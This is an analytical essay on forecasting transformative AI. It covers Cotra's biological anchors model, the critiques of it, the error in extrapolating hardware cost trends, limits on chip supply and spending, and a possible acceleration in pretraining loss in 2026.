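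The simplified calculation separates the two sources of error. With Hernandez and Brown's rate of 1.7 unchanged, the gap closes in about 25 years, in 2045. Cotra's adjustment therefore delayed the date by about seven years, and the study's own rate delayed it by eight or nine more. She adjusted in the wrong direction, but a forecaster who fully trusted the best available study would still have assumed a rate that was far too slow.

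Alexander's explanation is that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies tenfold with the task's difficulty. By 2019, researchers had already found most of the easy savings on a task that AlexNet could do in 2012. Tasks at the limit of what models can do leave more room for improvement.

Researchers still dispute how fast algorithms improve. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, and counts better training data as part of that progress. Attempts to add up the gains from individual inventions find much less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes a factor of two or three to networks that use only some of their parameters for each word, and a factor of less than 1.5 to five other well-known refinements combined. At threefold a year, all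 of these gains together would amount to less than a year and a half of progress. If that rate is right, most of the progress must come from elsewhere, and it is harder to say how long it will last.

### Later revisions

In 2022 Cotra moved her median estimate for transformative AI to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. Her main reason was that she now required less of the AI. She thought AI that automated most AI research would soon lead to the other capabilities, and that it could learn programming from short tasks with quick feedback. This made the short-horizon anchor more plausible, and she added an anchor that needed even less compute, based on language models scaled up to roughly the size of a brain.

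She also found that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or nearly ten. This correction equals only about two and a half years of growth at 2.4-fold a year. It also removes the close match for 2025, since $1 billion would then have bought about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, well above what any known training run has used.

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended the framework in 2023. In Cotra's model, progress in hardware and algorithms follows fixed trends regardless of what AI can do. In Davidson's, AI systems take over a growing share of research tasks, so better AI speeds up the research that produces it. According to Alexander, this change moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

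Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model predicts AI that could automate the whole economy in about 2030. Epoch AI's growth rates, to which Alexander attributes this date, account for only about half of the change. On their own, they moved the model's date from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also assumed that the systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and therefore cut the effective compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. The 2.5% is a judgement based on little data, and Crox's scenarios range from 1% to 10%.

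Cotra has continued to shorten her timelines. In a later exchange with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, she gave even odds that AI would reach a milestone well short of transformative AI by 2031 or 2032. In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of that year. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a human expert 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. She had expected the best model to take until December to reach 24 hours. She still thought full automation of AI research was more likely within three to five years than within one, but for the first time she saw no solid trend that ruled out its happening soon. By then she was extrapolating from what models could do, and her argument did not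 use brain computation.

### Objections to the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, attacked the whole approach in a 2021 essay that called it "the trick that never works". He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can learn almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant, so he thought Cotra's dates were too late. He offered few dates of his own, although Alexander's earlier review, *Biological Anchors*, mentions a not entirely serious bet at even odds on 2030.

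Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made. She had not claimed that developers would build transformative AI by training one huge model with 2020 methods, or presented the year when this became affordable as her overall forecast. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the specific weaknesses critics had raised but still found the method useful for setting limits, because if brute force would be affordable by some date, a cleverer method could only bring transformative AI sooner.

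This reply answers Yudkowsky's objection, but it leaves the report with only an upper bound on the date, which is much less informative than a median. The reply also works only if brute force would succeed at all. The evidence so far partly supports each side. Alexander notes that no new paradigm has displaced deep learning and that progress has stayed measurable in effective compute, as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky had reasoned that AI would come early if *either* deep learning succeeded quickly or someone found a replacement, and quick success for deep learning now looks likely.

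The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected that the result depends on Moore's law continuing. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, any finite requirement becomes affordable, however absurd the anchor. Cotra's inputs support this. By the late 2070s, hardware reaches its assumed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar and 1% of GDP is about $1.2 trillion, enough to pay for the evolution anchor after its 100,000-fold reduction. If the price instead stays at its 2025 level and nothing else changes, the largest run even in 2100 is only about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is too small for the medium-horizon anchor.

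Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth, and that working out a date from them is still useful. This is a weak defence of the 2020 model, because a meteor is unlikely, whereas Cotra needed decades of further price falls. In her model, little else was still growing quickly after the 2040s. The objection is weaker now because hardware contributes a smaller share of the growth. In the simplified calculation, cheaper hardware closes 30% of the gap with Cotra's yearly factors, but only 14% with a hardware factor of 1.4 and Crox's total of 10.7. If spending keeps growing and algorithms keep improving at those rates, the gap closes before a slowdown in chips matters much.

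The economist David Roodman criticised the report for mixing anchors that contradict one another. If the lifetime anchor is right, the evolution anchor is wrong by a factor of 10¹³, and their average matches neither estimate. The median then depends largely on the weights, which Cotra set by judgement. Alexander points out that using only the most plausible anchor, a brain-like network with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the result, because the extreme anchors cancel out. He admits that this may have been luck. Still, it shows that the extreme anchors did not cause the error in the date.

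Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found the model overconfident. Cotra gave the requirement a wide distribution but fixed the rate at which prices fall and, for each anchor, the rate at which algorithms improve. Uncertainty about these rates compounds every year. If she had let the algorithmic factor range from 1.3 to 3.0, the simplified calculation would have given dates from 2036 to 2052, even without any uncertainty about the anchors, and the model would have assigned more than 8% probability to the years before 2030. Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* puts the most likely period at 2025 to 2040.

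Cotra published her spreadsheet so that readcould enter their own values. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo recalls doing so at the time and getting a median of about 2030. This is a point in the framework's favor, but it also means that the same equations produced dates twenty years apart, depending on inputs that no one had measured.

Defenders can fairly say that the forecast has not failed yet. Cotra was forecasting a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, not the first system that someone calls human-level, and a 50% chance by 2052 is compatible with a wide range of dates. She still had change on that scale in mind in a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, when she saw a good chance that the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers. But measurements have refuted the assumed rate of algorithmic progress, and correcting it moves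 the median earlier whether or not transformative AI has arrived.

The anchors are harder to check. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, the largest known training run of 2025 was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is ten times the median of the lifetime anchor, which requires the least compute. The resulting model did not transform the economy, which counts somewhat against that anchor. The run was still about a thousand times smaller than the short-horizon anchor and more than 100,000 times smaller than the medium-horizon one.

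## How far a hardware trend can be extended

Cotra's model assumed that the price of computation falls at one fixed rate, and Hobbhahn objected that an error in such a rate compounds every year. Testing forecasts against past data can show how large the error becomes. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polyester fibre and beer. For each technology, they forecast costs from a past year using only the trend of the preceding years, then compared the forecast with the actual costs.

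### A formula for the error

The method treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock.

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and the shocks are random with standard deviation K. A shock is permanent, so an industry that has a bad year continues from its new position and does not catch up with the old line. A forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and projects it τ years ahead. Measured in units of the estimated K, the expected squared error is

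(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

- **τ** comes from future shocks. The variances of independent shocks add up, so τ years bring τ times the variance of one year. This error remains even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly.
- **τ²/m** comes from misjudging the drift. An average of m noisy changes has a variance of K²/m. A mistake in the yearly rate grows τ-fold over τ years, and squaring it gives τ².
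- **(m − 1)/(m − 3)** corrects for having to estimate K as well. It is close to 1 for a long record and equals 2 when m is 5.

Misjudging the drift matters more than future shocks once τ exceeds m, that is, once someone forecasts further ahead than the record reaches back.

The transistor record in this dataset has a drift of −0.50, which means that cost fell 39% a year, and noise of 0.24. It contains 37 yearly changes. For a forecast 30 years ahead,

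36/34 × (30 + 900/37) ≈ 57.5, and √57.5 × 0.24 ≈ 1.82.

The typical error is therefore a factor of e^1.82, or about 6, over a period in which the trend cuts the cost by a factor of three million. That error is equivalent to 1.82 / 0.50 ≈ 3.6 years of the trend. For a forecaster with only five yearly changes, the calculation gives 2 × (30 + 180) = 420 and √420 × 0.24 ≈ 4.9. The typical error is then a factor of e^4.9, which is more than 100 and equivalent to about ten years of the trend.

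AI forecasters often have even less data. Epoch AI's newer series on chip price-performance covers 2023 to 2025, which gives two year-to-year changes, but the formula needs at least four.

### Why the real error is larger

Good and bad years tend to come in runs, so shocks cancel out more slowly than the simple formula assumes. Farmer and Lafond observed squared errors about twice as large as the formula predicts, and could match them by carrying 63% of each year's random shock over into the next year. With that change, the typical 30-year error for transistors rises from a factor of 6 to a factor of 12, which is equivalent to five years of trend.

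The choice of technologies also makes the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil and nuclear power. They based that decision on each technology's complete record, which no forecaster at the time would have had. Their main test covered forecasts up to 20 years ahead, and beyond about 11 years progress tended to be somewhat slower than forecast.

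Later transistor costs were a harder test of the method. By Mack's figures, the cost of a transistor fell 17.5% a year in the decade to about 2015, or roughly 7-fold in total. A drift of −0.50 would have given a 148-fold fall. The difference is a factor of 22, while the typical ten-year error, even with correlated shocks, is a factor of 3.3. On a logarithmic scale the miss is about 2.6 typical errors, which has a probability of less than 1% under the model. The comparison is rough because Mack's figures and the transistor record measure cost differently, but it suggests that a long, steady record can make a forecaster too confident that the trend will continue.

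### What keeps a trend going

The transistor record was unusually steady. Technologies that improve faster generally improve less evenly, and a line fitted across all 53 technologies gives an expected noise of 0.40 for one improving as fast as the transistor, whose actual noise was 0.24. The chip industry's shared roadmaps are a plausible reason. If so, the steadiness depended on firms continuing to invest.

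Wright's law makes a hardware trend's dependence on investment explicit. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, observed that the cost of an aeroplane fell by a constant fraction each time cumulative production doubled. Cost is therefore proportional to (cumulative production)^−b. If cumulative production grows at a steady exponential rate r, cost falls at the steady rate b × r, and the data fit Moore's law equally well.

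This makes it hard to tell the two laws apart. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested both on 51 products and technologies and found that they forecast about equally well. The team gave Wright's law an advantage by supplying it with the production figures for the years being forecast, but in most cases cumulative production had grown so smoothly that these figures added little information beyond the date.

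Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when growth in production speeds up or slows down. Suppose the cumulative computing power of all AI chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year while performance per dollar grows 49%, roughly the current rates. The exponent b in Wright's law is then ln 1.49 / ln 2.5 ≈ 0.44. If sales slowed so that cumulative capacity doubled only every two years, performance per dollar would double every 2 / 0.44 ≈ 4.6 years, instead of every 1.7 years. Forecasts that multiply a spending trend by a hardware trend usually treat the two as independent. If Wright's law describes cause and effect, a slowdown in spending reduces training compute both by shrinking budgets and by slowing the fall in prices.

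It is uncertain whether greater production causes prices to fall. Falling prices also raise sales, so causation may run the other way. Lafond and colleagues also cite studies of technologies that improved greatly before anyone had produced much of them.

Moore's law has also depended on growing research effort. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as much research effort in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. They measured effort as chip firms' research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker. Their estimate implies that the industry had to double its research effort about every ten years to keep the pace constant. The industry did this for four decades, so the finding does not establish when the trend must end.

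Chip factories have become more expensive as well. A leading factory cost between $1 billion and $2 billion in the mid-1990s and about $20 billion in the early 2020s, a doubling roughly every seven years. That is slower than Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, which holds that the cost doubles every four years. Even so, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still make the most advanced processors. A decision by any one of them to delay a new generation therefore affects the trend far more than a single company's decision would have in Moore's day.

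### Three forecasts of a slowdown

In January 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time. They calculated that if it continued, the cost of the largest training run would reach US GDP within about five years. They also expected chip shortages and the difficulty of coordinating so many chips to slow growth, and suggested that researchers would need to rely more on better algorithms.

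The prediction that OpenAI's trend in training compute could not continue was correct. Extended from AlphaGo Zero to July 2025, the trend reaches about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, more than 50,000 times the compute used for Grok 4. But growth only slowed to about fivefold a year, and at that rate developers could still pay for several more orders of magnitude of compute. Forecasters who can prove that a trend must end therefore still know little about how fast growth will be afterward.

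Epoch AI addressed that question in 2022 by assuming that training compute would go back from doubling every 6 months to its older pace of about every 20 months. Updating Carey's cost calculation gave three scenarios for how long the fast rate could last:

| Scenario | Computation becomes ten times cheaper every | Fast growth lasts | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | 8 years | 75% |
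| Middle | 7 years | 12 years | 20% |
| Bullish | 4 years | 18 years | 5% |

Epoch AI then simulated 10,000 paths, each moving gradually from the fast rate to the slow one. The median path passed the middle of Cotra's requirements, about 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP, in August 2046, with a 95% interval from 2039 to 2060. It passed the lowest of her anchors in 2030 and the highest in 2072. These dates assume no algorithmic progress.

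Epoch AI called the results projections, not predictions, and deliberately left out cost. Whether anyone could afford the 2046 run depends on the hardware trend. Suppose a dollar bought 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2025, which is Cotra's corrected figure. If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, as she assumed, the run would cost about $17 trillion. If price-performance keeps growing 49% a year, it would cost about $1.3 trillion.

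So far the projection has been too low. It put the largest training run of 2025 at 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with an upper limit of 1.4 × 10²⁶. Grok 4 used more than three times that limit.

In *Predicting GPU performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu estimated when physical limits would stop GPUs from getting faster. Using data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, they found that transistor size and the number of processing cores explained almost all the gains in speed. Assuming that transistors cannot shrink below roughly the size of an atom, they projected that progress would end between 2027 and 2035, with a single GPU performing 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic.

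Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, reaches about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s by this measure, and its successor, the B200, reaches only about 8 × 10¹³, even though it joins two large pieces of silicon. This small gain may not mean that the predicted plateau has arrived early, because developers no longer train large models mainly in 32-bit arithmetic, and Nvidia has given the space on its chips to circuits for shorter numbers. In 8-bit arithmetic, the B200 performs more than 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, about twice as many as the H100. The model may therefore predict 32-bit speed correctly and still be a poor guide to training compute. However, shorter numbers cannot supply gains for long, since a designer who has gone from 32 bits to 4 can halve the length only twice more.

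### Chip supply and spending in 2026

Chip supply is now a more immediate limit than the size of atoms. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If supply kept growing 2.5-fold a year and frontier training compute fivefold, the largest training run's share of new capacity would double each year. If that share were 1% today, it would reach 100% in less than seven years, leaving nothing for competitors or for running the finished models.

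Developers have partly avoided this limit by training for longer. In Epoch AI's breakdown of growth in training compute since 2018, more and faster chips together multiplied compute by 2.4 a year, about as fast as chip supply is growing now. Longer training accounted for the rest, but if three-month runs kept getting 1.53 times longer each year, a run started five years later would take more than two years, and its methods and chips would be out of date before it finished.

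Once training runs stop getting longer and stop taking a larger share of chips, their compute can grow only as fast as supply. A thousandfold increase takes 7.5 years at 2.5-fold a year, compared with 4.3 years at fivefold. Starting from Grok 4, growth of 2.5-fold a year would bring the largest run to about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in mid-2030. This is almost exactly the median for 2030 in Epoch AI's 2022 projection, so the projection may prove accurate for that year even though it missed in 2025.

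Chip supply does not yet prevent a larger training run. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, it could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, ten times the compute used for Grok 4. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. That would be a 2.5-fold increase over Colossus 2 in about 14 months, so the largest sites are also growing by much less than fivefold a year. Because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, companies have already started most of the sites that could host a record run in 2028.

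Spending is rising faster than chip supply. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These sums cover all of each company's computing, including serving customers.

Lohn and Musser's argument applies again at this scale. The US economy produces a little over $30 trillion a year, and Cotra's ceiling for a single training run is 1% of that. If Anthropic's spending grew fourfold each year, it would pass that ceiling in about a year and a half and equal the whole economy in less than five years. Spending growth must slow within a few years, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. When spending growth slows, price-performance will account for most of the growth in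 compute, as it did before 2010.

### Trends that speed up

A trend can also break by speeding up. In 2010, a forecaster with fifty years of data would have expected training compute to keep doubling about every 20 months, growing by a factor of about 500 in 15 years. Instead, it doubled every six months and grew about a billionfold. The forecast would have been too low by a factor of two million because it missed increases in spending and parallel computing, which could not have been predicted from chip prices.

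A possible new break appeared in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress in this kind of prediction underlies most advances in AI.

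In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by less than the one before, so steady growth in compute should have produced a gradual slowdown.

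In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous writer gw offers a less dramatic explanation for the steep line. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In March 2026 it finished a model that combined the research accumulated over that time, and it then had plenty of unused computing power for quick further increases. On this account, the line is steep because OpenAI is catching up, and it should flatten once the backlog is gone.

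The old rate does look unusually low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while OpenAI's models improved greatly through later stages of training. He also reports doubts about the measurement, because the test sample is small and the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into units, introduced with GPT-4o in 2024. Larger units are each harder to predict, so without a correction the figures would hide some of the early progress and exaggerate the contrast with 2026.

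Data from other developers could help to distinguish a general acceleration from one company's recovery. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The curve also falls over time, but Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cautions that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which it learns to solve problems and write code.

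That later stage may have produced an acceleration of its own. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on several measures from about the time reasoning models appeared. It finds only a single straight-line trend on WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks of this kind. A forecaster who had followed only chip prices or only WeirdML would have missed the acceleration.
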